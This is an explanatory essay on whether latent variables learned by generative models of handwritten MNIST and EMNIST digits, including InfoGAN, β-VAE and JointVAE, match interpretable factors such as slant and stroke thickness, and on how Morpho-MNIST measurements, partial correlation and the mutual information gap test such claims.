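# Do the latent variables learned from handwritten digits match interpretable factors?

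## Latent variables, generative factors and the EMNIST digits

A generative model is a computer program that learns from many examples how to produce new ones of the same kind. A model trained on scans of handwritten digits can draw a 4 that nobody wrote. It builds each image from a list of internal numbers called latent variables. When researchers change one of these numbers and keep the rest fixed, the image sometimes changes in a way that has an everyday name, such as thicker strokes or a lean to the right. Castro, Tan and colleagues observed in *Morpho-MNIST* (2019) that researchers often count it as a success when single latent variables capture such style variations.

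It is less clear how much a thickening stroke proves. The variable might control thickness alone, or thickness together with something that the eye misses. It might match something the writer did, or something the scanning software did afterwards. The same doubt arises whenever people try to learn from a model's internal variables. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction* that much scientific and medical data has no labels, and that generative models could condense it into a few meaningful axes of variation. People can learn little from those axes unless they can tell what the axes mean.

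### One image of a 3

An image of a handwritten 3 is usually stored as a grid of 28 rows and 28 columns, or 784 pixels, each holding a whole number from 0 to 255 (full ink). If those numbers are picked at random, the image almost always looks like static. Legible 3s make up a tiny share of the possible images, and they differ from one another in comparatively few ways.

An encoder is a function that takes an image's 784 pixel values and returns the latent variables, perhaps ten numbers. A decoder is a function *g* that takes the latent variables *w* and returns an image *x* = *g*(*w*). An autoencoder is a network made of both, trained together so that the output image resembles the input. Because only ten numbers pass from the encoder to the decoder, the network has to keep what distinguishes one digit from another and drop most of the rest.

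Two models related to the autoencoder matter for the digit experiments. A variational autoencoder (VAE) encodes each latent variable as a probability distribution instead of a single number, and its training penalises distributions that differ from a simple reference distribution, usually a bell curve. Decoding ten random numbers drawn from the reference distribution then gives a new digit. A normalizing flow is a single invertible network that serves as the encoder in one direction and the decoder in the other. Because it loses no information, it needs as many latent variables as there are pixels, 784 for a digit. Most of them should carry only noise.

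A latent traversal is the standard way to see what one latent variable does. Suppose we encode the 3 and its fourth latent variable is 0.3. We keep the other nine fixed, set the fourth to −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 in turn, decode each time, and print the five images in a row. If the 3s differ only in slant, the fourth variable seems to control it.

Sorrenson, Rother and Köthe (2020), in *Disentanglement by Nonlinear ICA with General Incompressible-flow Networks (GIN)*, trained a normalizing flow called GIN on digits. For each of several digits, they printed a row of images in which one latent variable runs from two standard deviations below its mean to two above, while all the others stay at their mean. Each row is therefore based on an average digit, not a particular image. Next to each row is a heat map of the pixels that change most.

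A traversal varies one latent variable at a time around one starting point. Separate rows for two variables may therefore not show that they interact, for example when the second thickens strokes only if the first is high. Ross and colleagues criticize traversals as explanations for this reason, since people must learn how the variables interact to understand the whole model.

### MNIST and EMNIST

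The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) collected the handwriting in both datasets used in the digit experiments. Its Special Database 19, released in 1995 and again in a more accessible format in 2016, contains sample forms from 3,600 writers and over 800,000 images of single characters with hand-checked class labels. The EMNIST paper gives the number of writers only as "over 500", alongside 3,699 completed forms. Some writers were Census Bureau employees and others were high-school students, whose digits are much harder to read.

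That difference is why MNIST was created. NIST had meant the employees' digits for training programs and the students' digits for testing them, so test results would reflect both the quality of a program and the difference between the two groups of writers. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe how they mixed the groups to make 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each set is half from employees and half from students, and no writer appears in both. MNIST became a standard benchmark for recognising digits, and people who build generative models later adopted it.

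*EMNIST* (Cohen, Afshar and colleagues, 2017) extended the MNIST conversion to all 814,255 characters in Special Database 19, including letters. Of these, 402,953 are digits. The EMNIST Digits set has 28,000 examples of each digit, split into 240,000 training images and 40,000 test images. Sorrenson and colleagues trained GIN on the training images. There are four times as many as in MNIST's training set, which gives a model more chance to pick up variations that few writers show.

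Both datasets start from black-and-white scans of 128 by 128 pixels and end with grey images of 28 by 28, but the steps in between differ. For MNIST, LeCun and colleagues shrank each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels while keeping its proportions, which produced the grey levels. They then placed the digit in the 28 by 28 frame with its centre of mass, the average position of its ink, in the middle.

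The exact program for these steps did not survive. Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, rebuilt it by matching their own output to the MNIST images until the two agreed almost pixel for pixel, and they found that the original processing had left artifacts in MNIST. A rounding error puts the average digit half a pixel away from the true centre, and a quirk in the resampling code leaves faint periodic patterns inside thick strokes. These artifacts matter to a program that learns from the images, since a classifier trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard MNIST test set. A generative model could also learn them, and one of its latent variables could then represent an effect of the software instead of a feature of the handwriting.

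Cohen and colleagues followed the general plan of MNIST but changed the steps:

- They blur the scan slightly (a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of one pixel) to soften the edges.
- They crop it to the box that just encloses the digit.
- They centre the crop in a square whose side equals the digit's longer dimension, so that the proportions stay as they were, and add an empty border of two pixels.
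- They shrink the square to 28 by 28 by bicubic interpolation, which computes each new pixel from a neighbourhood of old ones, and stretch the grey levels to the range from 0 to 255.

An EMNIST digit fills nearly the whole frame, while an MNIST digit stays within 20 pixels. The two datasets also centre digits differently. A 7 has much of its ink in the top bar, so its centre of mass lies above the middle of its outline. MNIST shifts the 7 down to compensate, and EMNIST does not. Both conversions scale each digit separately, which removes the original size of the writing and affects later measurements of height and thickness. Results from one dataset need not carry over to the other, even though both come from the same forms.

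### Why digits, and what nobody wrote down

Digits suit the question partly because anyone can see, without training, whether a generated 3 is still a 3 or has turned into an 8. With medical scans or recordings of cells, only a specialist could make a comparable judgment, and even a specialist might not be able to.

Several shape properties of a digit, called morphometrics, can also be measured. Castro and colleagues compute five of them from the image alone: stroke length, stroke thickness, and the digit's width, height and slant. A researcher can then report stroke thickness in pixels instead of judging it by eye, for both real and generated digits.

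A generative factor is a variable in the real process behind the data, such as how far a writer slants the pen strokes. The digits come with no list of these factors. Some datasets have such a list because a program drew the images. dSprites, a common benchmark, consists of small black-and-white pictures of simple shapes, and five factors determine each picture completely: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. A researcher can compare a model's latent variables with these five true factors.

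Little is recorded about how people wrote the digits. The class of each MNIST digit is known, and Yadav and Bottou could trace each one to an anonymous writer number and to the part of the NIST collection it came from. NIST's description of the database covers the forms, the character images, the checked classes and some software, but not the writers' pens, grip or speed. NIST also blanked out the writer's name on its example form.

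Sorrenson and colleagues sketch how the missing process might work. A person decides to write a particular digit, the decision shapes a set of hidden variables, and these determine the motion of the hand, which leaves the ink. Their model uses the digit label as a stand-in for the decision. The label is a conditioning variable, meaning extra information observed with each image that the distribution of the latent variables depends on. They call it a "plausible proxy" for unobserved causes in the brain, but it is a coarse one, because the label 7 covers sevens with and without a crossbar, and the writer surely knew which kind they were going to write.

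Words such as slant, width and thickness describe how a digit looks to a reader, and they may not match the variables that produced it. A digit can lean because the writer learned a slanted hand or because the paper lay at an angle, and the image looks much the same in either case.

### Disentangled and identifiable

A representation is disentangled when each latent variable controls one distinct generative factor, and entangled otherwise. Suppose that digits varied only in slant and width. A disentangled model would have one latent variable for slant and one for width. An entangled model might have one variable that rises with slant plus width and another that rises with slant minus width. The entangled model can draw exactly the same digits, since adding and subtracting its two variables gives back slant and width. But each of its traversals changes both slant and width, so a person who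 wanted a narrower 3 with the same slant would have to move both variables at once.

Latent variables are identifiable when the data and the model's assumptions determine them uniquely, apart from their order and the scale each is measured on. These exceptions are harmless because it makes no difference whether slant is variable 2 or variable 5, and changing the scale is like converting a temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Sorrenson and colleagues prove a result of this form for the case in which both the true and the learned variables follow bell curves given the label, with enough distinct labels and some further conditions. Each true factor *z* then equals *aw* + *b* for exactly one learned variable *w*, with fixed numbers *a* and *b*. For example, if *z* were slant in degrees and *w* ran from −2 to 2, the relation might be *z* = 8*w* + 5.

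A model can be disentangled without its variables being identifiable. One training run might separate slant from width while a second run on the same images mixes them and fits equally well, because the images alone do not determine the factors. The neat traversal from the first run would then be due to chance, and would give no reason to expect that the separated variables are the ones the writers used.

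### Measurement, recovery and understanding

People who say that a latent variable "is" stroke thickness can mean at least three things, and each calls for its own test.

Measurement is the least demanding test. A variable passes if adjusting it changes one property that a program can compute from the generated images and leaves the other measured properties roughly the same. The test requires no information about the writer. However, a variable can pass because no one measured another property that it also changes.

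Recovery requires a learned variable to equal one of the variables that produced the data, up to a shift and a rescaling. Researchers can check this directly on dSprites, but MNIST and EMNIST provide no true variables to compare against. A claim of recovery on those datasets therefore has to rely on a theorem such as the one above and an argument that handwriting satisfies its assumptions. Sorrenson and colleagues acknowledge that handwriting may not satisfy them exactly.

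To understand a latent variable, a person must be able to say what it does and use it. Ross and colleagues test this with a task in which a participant sees a generated digit and a target digit, and adjusts sliders, one per latent variable, until the two match. They expect participants who know what each slider means to match the digits faster and more reliably.

Stroke thickness shows that a variable can pass some of the tests and fail another. Suppose a model has a variable that thickens every digit and leaves slant, width and height alone. It passes measurement, and most people would probably learn to use its slider within a minute. But it fails recovery, because it combines several causes of thickness and doesn't match any one of them. Castro and colleagues trace differences in thickness among the MNIST digits to the pen, the force of the hand and the rescaling of the original scans.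 For example, two 3s written with the same pen and the same force might both have strokes 6 pixels wide in the scan, although one digit is 60 pixels tall and the other 30. MNIST's conversion makes both digits 20 pixels tall, so their strokes become 2 and 4 pixels wide. The thickness variable would put them far apart, although they differed only in size when written.

A variable could also pass recovery and still be hard to interpret. Suppose that one exactly matched the moment in writing a 3 when the wrist begins to turn. Changing it might shift the upper curve a little, tighten the waist and flatten the lower curve. Several morphometrics would change at once, and a person looking at the row of images might have no word for what they saw.

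## Naming latent variables by eye: InfoGAN and JointVAE on MNIST

Two papers on MNIST did much to spread the idea that a generative model can separate slant, width and thickness without labels. *InfoGAN* (Chen, Duan and colleagues, 2016) described a model with a few inputs reserved for recognisable properties. *Learning Disentangled Joint Continuous and Discrete Representations* (Dupont, 2018) obtained a slightly longer list of properties from a variational autoencoder. By 2018, the survey *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* already listed digit type, rotation and width among the things that InfoGAN's code had "successfully encoded". For the style variables, the evidence in both papers consisted of latent traversals and the names that the researchers gave those variables.

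### How InfoGAN ties a code to the image

InfoGAN extends the generative adversarial network (GAN), which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. The discriminator takes an image, either a real digit or a generated one, and outputs the probability that it is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to make this estimate more accurate and the generator to make it less accurate, until the generated digits pass for real ones. A GAN has no encoder, and its latent variables are the generator's random inputs. Nothing in GAN training ties a particular input to a particular feature, so the slant of a digit might depend on all the inputs at once.

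Chen and colleagues split the input into noise *z* and a short code *c*, which they want to carry the recognisable properties. The split achieves nothing by itself, because a generator that draws the same images whatever the value of *c* can fool the discriminator just as well. They therefore add a term to the training objective, the mutual information between the code and the image:

*I*(*c*; *x*) = *H*(*c*) − *H*(*c*|*x*)

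Here *H*(*c*) is the uncertainty about the code before seeing the image, and *H*(*c*|*x*) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing it. If the code takes one of ten equally likely values, *H*(*c*) is ln 10, about 2.30. If the value can always be determined from the image, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is 2.30. If the images look the same for all ten values, it is 0.

Computing this exactly would require the true probability of each code value given an image, which nobody has. InfoGAN uses an estimate from a third network, *Q*, which shares most of its layers with the discriminator. *Q* takes a generated image and outputs a probability for each code value, or a bell curve if the code is continuous. This gives a lower bound:

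*L* = average of ln *Q*(*c*|*x*) + *H*(*c*) ≤ *I*(*c*; *x*)

The gap between the mutual information and *L* is the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the true probabilities and those from *Q*. KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another and is never negative, so *L* never exceeds the mutual information. If *Q* assigns 0.9 to the correct value on every image, *L* is ln 0.9 + 2.30, or about 2.20, and the mutual information must be at least that large. If *Q* assigns 0.1 to each value, *L* is 0. Training adjusts both *Q* and the generator to raise *L*, alongside the usual adversarial training with the discriminator.

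Nothing in *L* is specific to handwriting. A code that changed the grey level of one corner would score as well as a code for slant, provided *Q* could recover the code from the image. The discriminator presumably rules out the corner code, since real digits don't have grey corners. The generator has to express the code through some variation found in real digits, but the objective doesn't require that people have a word for it.

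### What Chen and colleagues saw

On MNIST, InfoGAN's generator had 74 inputs: 62 noise variables, ten numbers representing a code with ten equally likely values, and two continuous codes drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. In a run with only the ten-way code, the lower bound on the mutual information between the code and the generated images quickly reached its maximum of 2.30. An ordinary GAN with the same *Q* attached, but whose generator was not trained to use the code, showed little mutual information between them.

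Changing the ten-way code usually changed the generated digit. When Chen and colleagues matched each of the code's values to a digit, it classified MNIST digits with an error rate of 5%. They used the labels only for this matching, after training. This measured error rate is by far the strongest evidence in the MNIST part of the paper.

InfoGAN named its two continuous codes by looking at traversals. One code, labeled rotation, turned digits from left-leaning to right-leaning, and the other, labeled width, made them narrower or wider. Earlier, the paper had described the ideal result as one variable for digit identity and two more for the digit's angle and stroke thickness. Finding width instead of thickness is some evidence that the researchers did not simply see what they had hoped to see. It also means that choosing two continuous codes did not determine which two properties would appear.

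Chen and colleagues gave InfoGAN no labels, but they designed its codes knowing that MNIST has ten classes and that handwriting varies smoothly in a few ways. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, object that InfoGAN needs such prior knowledge because its performance is sensitive to the number and distribution of the codes.

### The β-VAE objective

Higgins and colleagues proposed a change to the VAE that removes this design step. Training a VAE maximises, for each image, a reconstruction score minus a penalty, and the β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β:

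average of ln *p*(*x*|*w*) − β × KL(*q*(*w*|*x*) ‖ *p*(*w*))

The first term is high when the decoder can rebuild the image *x* from the latent variables *w*. The second measures how far the encoder's distribution for this image, *q*, lies from the reference distribution *p*, a standard bell curve for each variable. If the encoder gives a variable mean μ and standard deviation σ, its share of the penalty is

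½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A variable with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image has a KL penalty of zero and carries no information about the image. A variable that places one image precisely at 2, with σ = 0.1, has a penalty of about 3.8 for that image. Encoding that value lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction score by more than 3.8 when β = 1, as in the ordinary VAE, or by more than 15 when β = 4.

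Higgins and colleagues derive the formula from the problem of reconstructing the input as well as possible while keeping the KL divergence below a fixed limit. β is the multiplier that enforces the limit. They hypothesise that under a tight limit the most efficient encoding gives each independent factor its own variable. But a large β blurs reconstructions and can lose factors that change only a few pixels. If β is too high or too low, the variables come out entangled.

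Higgins et al. tested whether latent variables match known factors using 737,280 generated images of hearts, ovals and squares, the data behind dSprites. They took pairs of images that shared one factor, such as scale, and trained a simple classifier to identify the shared factor from the latent variables. It succeeded 99.2% of the time with a β-VAE, 73.5% with InfoGAN and 61.6% with an ordinary VAE. They did not report an experiment on MNIST. They found that alignment with factors intuitive to humans was very common but wrote that it "is not guaranteed". Where no labels exist, they recommend choosing β by looking at traversals, so the visual check helps select the model as well as describe it.

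### JointVAE and the digit type

Dupont tried a large range of settings for the β-VAE on MNIST, and none produced disentangled variables. In his traversals, changing one variable turned an 8 into a 9 or a 0. He argues that a continuous variable is poorly suited to representing a choice among ten separate digits, so the digit type spreads over several variables and mixes with the style.

JointVAE adds a discrete variable with ten possible values to the β-VAE. Training requires every step from encoder to decoder to change smoothly, and picking exactly one of ten values is not a smooth step. JointVAE therefore samples ten positive weights that sum to 1 from a Gumbel-softmax distribution, which usually puts nearly all of the weight on one value. The decoder receives these ten weights and ten continuous variables.

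At first the discrete variable stayed unused, because the continuous variables took up all the information that the penalty allowed. Dupont fixed this by giving each kind of variable its own target:

reconstruction score − γ|KL(continuous) − *C*₁| − γ|KL(discrete) − *C*₂|

Each KL term now has to match a target value, *C*₁ or *C*₂, instead of just staying low, and γ (30 on MNIST) sets how strictly. Both targets rise from 0 towards 5 over the first 25,000 training steps, but the discrete one stops at ln 10, the most information a ten-way choice can carry. Dupont tracked each variable's KL term during training, which shows how much information the variable carries. Digit type emerged first, followed by angle and width. The KL terms of several variables stayed near zero, and those variables had no visible effect on the images. Dupont matched variables to factors "by visual inspection" and reported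 digit type, stroke thickness, angle and width.

The discrete variable gave the correct digit on 88.7% of test images. Dupont gave it ten values because he knew that there are ten digits. He reports that with fewer values, one value tends to cover two similar digits, such as 4 and 9 or 5 and 8. With more, the extra values tend to separate writing styles, such as 2s with and without a curl at the bottom, or 7s with and without a middle stroke. So the label "digit type" fits the variable when it has ten values. With twelve, it might represent something like "digit type, with two kinds of 7", which is arguably closer to what a writer chooses.

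Dupont notes that the quality of the separation can depend on the random seed, which sets the random starting point of training. Jeong and Song (2019), in *Learning Discrete and Continuous Factors of Data via Alternating Disentanglement*, trained JointVAE repeatedly on MNIST and measured the accuracy of its discrete variable. With ten continuous variables, as in Dupont's model, accuracy averaged 68.6% with a standard deviation of 9.2 points, and the best run reached 82.3%. With four, the average was 78.3% and the best run reached 92.8%. Their own model, CascadeVAE, averaged higher (84.2% with four continuous variables) but also varied a lot between runs. One set of JointVAE traversals therefore doesn't show whether a typical run would look as clean.

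### What a row of digits can support

A traversal changes one variable in the decoder's input, so any change in the image is an effect of that variable. It needs no labels or measuring program, and it can reveal properties that nobody thought to measure, such as the curl on a 2. It can also refute claims, as in Dupont's rows where an 8 becomes a 9, which show that those β-VAE variables do not control style alone. Chen and colleagues strengthened their case by printing the InfoGAN row beside one from an ordinary GAN, in which changing the same kind of code had no clear meaning.

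There is also some evidence that judging by eye works fairly well. On generated shapes, Higgins and colleagues found that the values of β they would have chosen by eye matched those they chose using their score. But the five factors behind those images are easy to tell apart. Handwriting varies in many ways at once, so the agreement may not hold for digits.

The most obvious problem is selection. For their 3D faces and chairs, Chen and colleagues report training five times and showing, for each factor, the result that most resembled earlier supervised work. They do not say whether they did the same for MNIST. Choosing the best run is a fair way to show that a result is possible, but it doesn't show how often a new run would produce it, and anyone learning from an unlabelled dataset has to work with the run they get.

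A subtler problem is that the names are ambiguous. Chen and colleagues call one code rotation, and Dupont calls his both "angle" and "slant". Rotating a 7 tilts the top bar along with the stem, while slanting it tilts the stem and leaves the bar level. On a 1 the two are almost impossible to tell apart, so a row of 1s would fit either name. Jeong and Song list the changes in their MNIST traversals as angle, width, stroke and thickness, without explaining how "stroke" differs from "thickness".

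A name can also leave out part of what a variable changes. Chen and colleagues found it remarkable that their generator did not simply stretch or rotate a digit, but also adjusted details such as thickness and stroke style to keep it natural-looking. Dupont, comparing JointVAE with InfoGAN, wrote that InfoGAN left width and thickness entangled. Both descriptions may be accurate, and the disagreement is about what a width variable should do. If people who write wide digits also tend to make thicker strokes, a variable that follows real handwriting should change both properties, and one that changes width alone will produce digits that few people write. A traversal can show which of these a variable does, but not which one "width" should mean.

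One variable may also do different things to different digits. A 1 has hardly any width apart from the thickness of its stroke, so a width variable cannot change it in the same way as a 0. Similarly, Chen and colleagues report that the relation between the code's value and a chair's direction varied with the type of chair. Dupont shows the four named MNIST variables on several digits, but his side-by-side comparison with the β-VAE runs JointVAE's continuous variables on a single digit, a 2. Traversals from a few starting digits can easily miss a variable that behaves oddly on other classes.

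The range of the traversal also matters. Chen and colleagues trained the continuous codes on values between −1 and 1 but plotted them from −2 to 2. They said this was to test whether the codes still made sense outside the training range, and they judged that they did. But the generator never received half of the plotted range in training, and the most extreme leans and widths appear at the ends. Dupont's range is more representative because it covers the middle 90% of the reference distribution, from about −1.64 to 1.64. Higgins and colleagues went from −3 to 3 on their photographs of faces. In a standard normal distribution, fewer than 5% of values lie beyond ±2, so an effect that appears only there is weak evidence of how most images differ.

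Castro and colleagues replaced some of these visual judgments with measurements of InfoGAN's digits. When Ross and colleagues tested people with traversals, the results did not distinguish good models from bad ones.

### Naming by eye in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still name variables this way. *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information* (Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi, 2025) builds on a sparse VAE, in which each image uses only some of the latent variables and the rest are set to exactly zero. For each image, the encoder outputs the probability that each variable is active. In the older sparse model, variational sparse coding, two images of a 4 may use quite different variables. To discourage this, the 2025 method compares every pair of images with the same label during training and penalizes differences in each variable's activation probability.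 It measures these differences with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, which is 0 when both probabilities are 0.9 and about 0.37 when one is 0.9 and the other 0.1.

They then averaged the activation probabilities for each digit and plotted them as a heat map. After training with the penalty, images of the same digit largely share the same variables. The penalty encourages this, so the heat map mainly confirms that the training worked. The sharing between different digits is more interesting, because the penalty compares only images with the same label. For example, the pattern for 9 resembles those for 1, 4 and 7.

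To find out what the variables do, they used traversals. Variable 2 is active for all digits, and they read it as thickness. Variable 18, also active for all, moves the image towards the diagonal, and they read it as rotation. They describe some variables as specific to a few digits:

- Variable 6 is active mainly for 4 and 9 and moves the point where the horizontal and vertical strokes cross.
- Variable 20 is active mainly for 3, 5 and 8 and changes the size of the lower loop.

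They also traversed the latent variables of the older sparse model, which lacks the class penalty. They found no variable that controlled thickness for all digits, only one that "may" control thickness for 4 and 9, and another for the lower loop of 3 and 5.

A variable that is active only for some digits solves part of the earlier difficulty. If variable 6 is switched off for a 0, we don't have to say what a stroke crossing means there. But the names are as vague as before. Sangari Abiz and colleagues say that variable 7 affects "curvature and shape" in certain digits, which could describe almost any change to a digit. They could have checked the thickness variable with the measuring tools that Castro and colleagues had published six years earlier, though those tools don't measure the size of a lower loop or the height of a crossing. Until someone writes a program to measure these properties,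 inspecting the images by eye may be the only test available.

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, see naming variables by eye as a problem. They write that when the true factors are unknown, researchers still rely largely on looking at reconstructed images to interpret each variable, which cannot work for data such as tables that have no natural picture. They add that some papers report a single training run, and that variables change order between runs, so variable 3 in one model may correspond to variable 7 in the next.

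Their alternative automates the traversal. For every image in the dataset, a program varies one latent variable over a range centred on the value that the encoder assigned to that image, decodes the results, and records how much each output feature varies. For small steps this is roughly

variance of the feature ≈ (slope of the feature with respect to the variable)² × variance of the steps

Averaging over all images gives a table of variables against features. Lang and colleagues repeat the procedure over several training runs and match up the variables between runs before combining the tables. This avoids relying on hand-picked examples or lucky runs, and it makes the traversal range an explicit choice. In patient records, the features have names, such as age or blood pressure, so the strong entries in a variable's row suggest what it means. In an image of a digit, the features are pixels,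 so each variable gets a map of the pixels that change, and a person still has to decide from the map whether to call the variable thickness.

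## Measuring the attributes: Morpho-MNIST

Castro and colleagues wrote a program that measures a digit's stroke length, stroke thickness, slant, width and height, and this program can replace part of this judgment. To find out whether a latent variable controls thickness, a researcher can generate a thousand digits, measure the thickness of each one and check how closely the measurements follow the variable.

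Measuring the image itself also provides a way to test decoders. Researchers can check an encoder against the true factors stored with dSprites, but a newly generated image has no stored factors, so they had usually judged decoders by eye. The morphometrics apply to both real and generated digits.

### From pixels to five numbers

Strokes in MNIST are often only two to four pixels wide, so counting whole pixels would give very coarse results. The program therefore prepares each image in four steps:

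1. It enlarges the image four times, to 112 by 112 pixels, with smooth interpolation.
2. It turns every pixel black or white. The cut-off is half the image's own range of intensity, which keeps thin or faint digits from disappearing.
3. For each ink pixel, it computes the distance to the nearest edge of the ink. This is the Euclidean distance transform.
4. It keeps only the ridges of that distance map, the points equally far from two or more edge points. They form the skeleton, a thin line along the middle of each stroke.

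Stroke length is the length of the skeleton. The program adds up the distances between neighbouring skeleton pixels, so a diagonal step counts as 1.41 and a straight step as 1. Castro and colleagues treat the skeleton as an approximation of the pen tip's path. The approximation fails where a writer went over the same line twice, because the skeleton contains that line only once.

Stroke thickness is twice the average distance from the skeleton to the stroke's edge. If the middle of a stroke lies 6 pixels from the edge in the enlarged image, the stroke is 12 pixels thick there, or 3 pixels at the original size.

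Slant depends on how the ink's horizontal position changes with its vertical position. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the intensity of the pixel in column *i* and row *j*, and let ī and j̄ be the column and row of the centre of mass. Then

α = arctan(−*S*₁₂ / *S*₂₂), where *S*₁₂ = Σ *x*ᵢⱼ(*i* − ī)(*j* − j̄) and *S*₂₂ = Σ *x*ᵢⱼ(*j* − j̄)²

The ratio *S*₁₂/*S*₂₂ is the slope of the best-fitting line that predicts column from row. Row numbers increase downwards, so the minus sign gives a forward lean a positive slant. A straight stroke that moves one pixel right for every five pixels up has a ratio of −0.2 and a slant of about 11°.

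This definition separates slant from rotation, whereas names such as "angle" could mean either. Castro and colleagues measure slant as a horizontal shear, which slides each row sideways, and give a different formula for rotation. But the shear formula uses all the ink, including ink unrelated to slant. For example, a thin-lined 7 with an upright stem 20 pixels tall and a bar reaching 10 pixels to its left gets a backward slant of about 14°, because the bar adds ink at the upper left. Slants are therefore easiest to compare among digits of one class, and a latent variable that turns a 1 into a 7 changes the measured slant even if no stroke leans differently.

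To measure width and height, the program fits a parallelogram with level top and bottom edges and sides that lean at the measured slant. The width of an upright box would also depend on the slant. For example, a 1 that is 20 pixels tall, with a 3-pixel stroke and a slant of 11°, needs an upright box about 7 pixels wide, but its parallelogram is about 3 pixels wide. The edges leave out 1% of the ink on each side, so a few stray pixels cannot inflate the result.

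### Partial correlation and the mutual information gap

After measuring the attributes, a researcher still has to work out which latent variable controls which attribute. Ordinary correlations can mislead when the latent variables are correlated with one another. For example, if latent variable 2 has a correlation of 0.8 with thickness and 0.5 with latent variable 1, then latent variable 1 may have a correlation of 0.4 with thickness without affecting it.

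Castro and colleagues use the partial correlation, which measures how an attribute *y* and a code *c*₁ vary together once the linear effect of the other codes has gone from both. With only one other code, *c*₂, it is

(*r*(*y*, *c*₁) − *r*(*y*, *c*₂) *r*(*c*₁, *c*₂)) / √((1 − *r*(*y*, *c*₂)²)(1 − *r*(*c*₁, *c*₂)²))

In the example, the numerator is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so the partial correlation between code 1 and the attribute is 0. With more codes, the program computes the partial correlation from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the attribute and all the codes.

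A single partial correlation can still mislead. If thickness equals the sum of two independent codes, each has a partial correlation of 1 with thickness, although neither controls it alone. If two codes carry nearly the same information, both can score near zero, because each may add little once the other is fixed. Castro and colleagues therefore warn that a low score may mean a code is entangled with others, and they tell readers to compare all the codes for one attribute. A partial correlation also detects only straight-line effects, so it would be about zero for a code that thickened strokes equally at both extremes.

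The mutual information gap (MIG) covers some of these cases. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, a different group from InfoGAN's, proposed it for datasets with known factors. For each factor *v*, they compute the mutual information with every latent variable, take the difference between the two highest values, and divide by the factor's entropy:

MIG(*v*) = (*I*_highest − *I*_second) / *H*(*v*)

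Suppose the latent variable most informative about slant carries 1.2 nats of information about it (nats are units based on natural logarithms), the second most informative carries 0.3, and the entropy of slant is 2.0. The MIG for slant is then (1.2 − 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.45. The model's overall score is the average over all factors.

The subtraction penalises both mixing and duplication. If the latent variables are mixtures such as slant plus width and slant minus width, both carry nearly the same information about slant, so the gap is close to zero. The gap also shrinks if one variable represents slant well and another repeats it. In the sum-of-two-codes example, where both partial correlations were 1, the MIG is zero.

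According to *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such scores, MIG measures whether a single latent variable expresses each factor, but not whether that variable also carries other factors. If one variable determined both thickness and height and no other variable affected either, both attributes would score well, even though moving that variable to get a thicker digit would also make the digit taller. The review describes a variant that starts from the joint entropy of the factor and its best variable. This entropy is higher when the variable carries anything else.

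Another difficulty in applying MIG to handwriting is that stroke thickness is continuous. Chen, Li and colleagues tested the score on generated images whose factors take a fixed list of values, such as 6 sizes and 40 rotations in dSprites. People usually sort continuous values into bins. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) uses 20 bins and 10,000 images. The number of bins affects the score. If the bins hold equal shares of the digits, the entropy is ln 20, about 3.0 nats, with 20 bins and about 4.6 with 100. The information in a noisy variable hardly grows once the bins are finer than the noise, so a gap of 0.9 nats, divided by the entropy, would score 0.30 with 20 bins and 0.20 with 100.

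Implementations also differ in what they bin. One by Locatello and colleagues uses only the mean of the encoder's distribution for each image. A VAE with a large β may encode an image as a wide distribution, and the mean omits that width. *Theory and Evaluation Metrics for Learning Disentangled Representations* (2019) reports that this implementation usually overestimates the MIG of such models. MIGs from different studies are therefore hard to compare, although scores from one program on similar models can still be informative.

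### Three InfoGAN runs

Castro and colleagues used both tests on three InfoGANs, models whose training rewards the generator when a second network can recover the codes from the image. The three differed in their codes and in their training digits:

| Run | Codes | Training digits |
|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN-A | one ten-way, two continuous | original MNIST |
| InfoGAN-B | one ten-way, three continuous | original, thinned and thickened, in equal parts |
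| InfoGAN-C | one ten-way, two continuous, two binary | original, swollen and fractured |

Run A used the same settings as the original MNIST experiment. Castro and colleagues encoded the test digits with the recognition network and compared the codes with the morphometrics. One continuous code captured most of the slant, which is consistent with the code that the InfoGAN paper named rotation. One value of the ten-way code clearly corresponded to the digit 1, which is much narrower than other digits and has a shorter stroke. Thickness was spread over several codes, so no single variable in run A represented it.

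For run B, Morpho-MNIST made thickness hard to miss by randomly thinning some digits by about 70% and thickening others by about 100%. It also gave the model a third continuous code. One code carried most of the slant and another most of the thickness, and the MIG for thickness was much higher than in run A. The MIG for slant was lower than for thickness because the ten-way code also picked up some of the slant. Because both the data and the number of codes changed from run A, the comparison does not show which change made the difference.

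The thickness code in run B also varied with height, since thicker digits tended to be taller. This is probably due in large part to the program thickening digits by growing the ink outwards by a fixed radius in every direction. Turning a 3-pixel stroke into a 6-pixel stroke adds 1.5 pixels all round, so a digit 20 pixels tall becomes about 23 pixels tall. Thinning shortens digits in the same way.

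Much of the variation in run B's data came from the amount of ink added or removed, which changes thickness and height together. A code that matched this amount exactly would pass the recovery test, but it would fail the measurement test if we require that a thickness variable not affect height.

The results so far come from inferring codes from images. To test the other direction, Castro and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of codes, generated a digit from each and measured the digits. The correlations were almost the same as before, so the codes seem to have the same meaning in the generator and the recognition network. This is stronger evidence for claims about control, because the researchers set the codes instead of estimating them.

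Measurements of generated images mean little if the images don't look like digits. Castro and colleagues suggest comparing the overall spread of the morphometrics in generated and real digits, and they tried this on three other models. Digits from a β-VAE and a GAN, each with 64 latent variables, did not differ significantly from the MNIST test set on these attributes in a statistical test (p = 0.31 and 0.19). A GAN with only two latent variables clearly failed the test, and its digits were concentrated in part of the real range.

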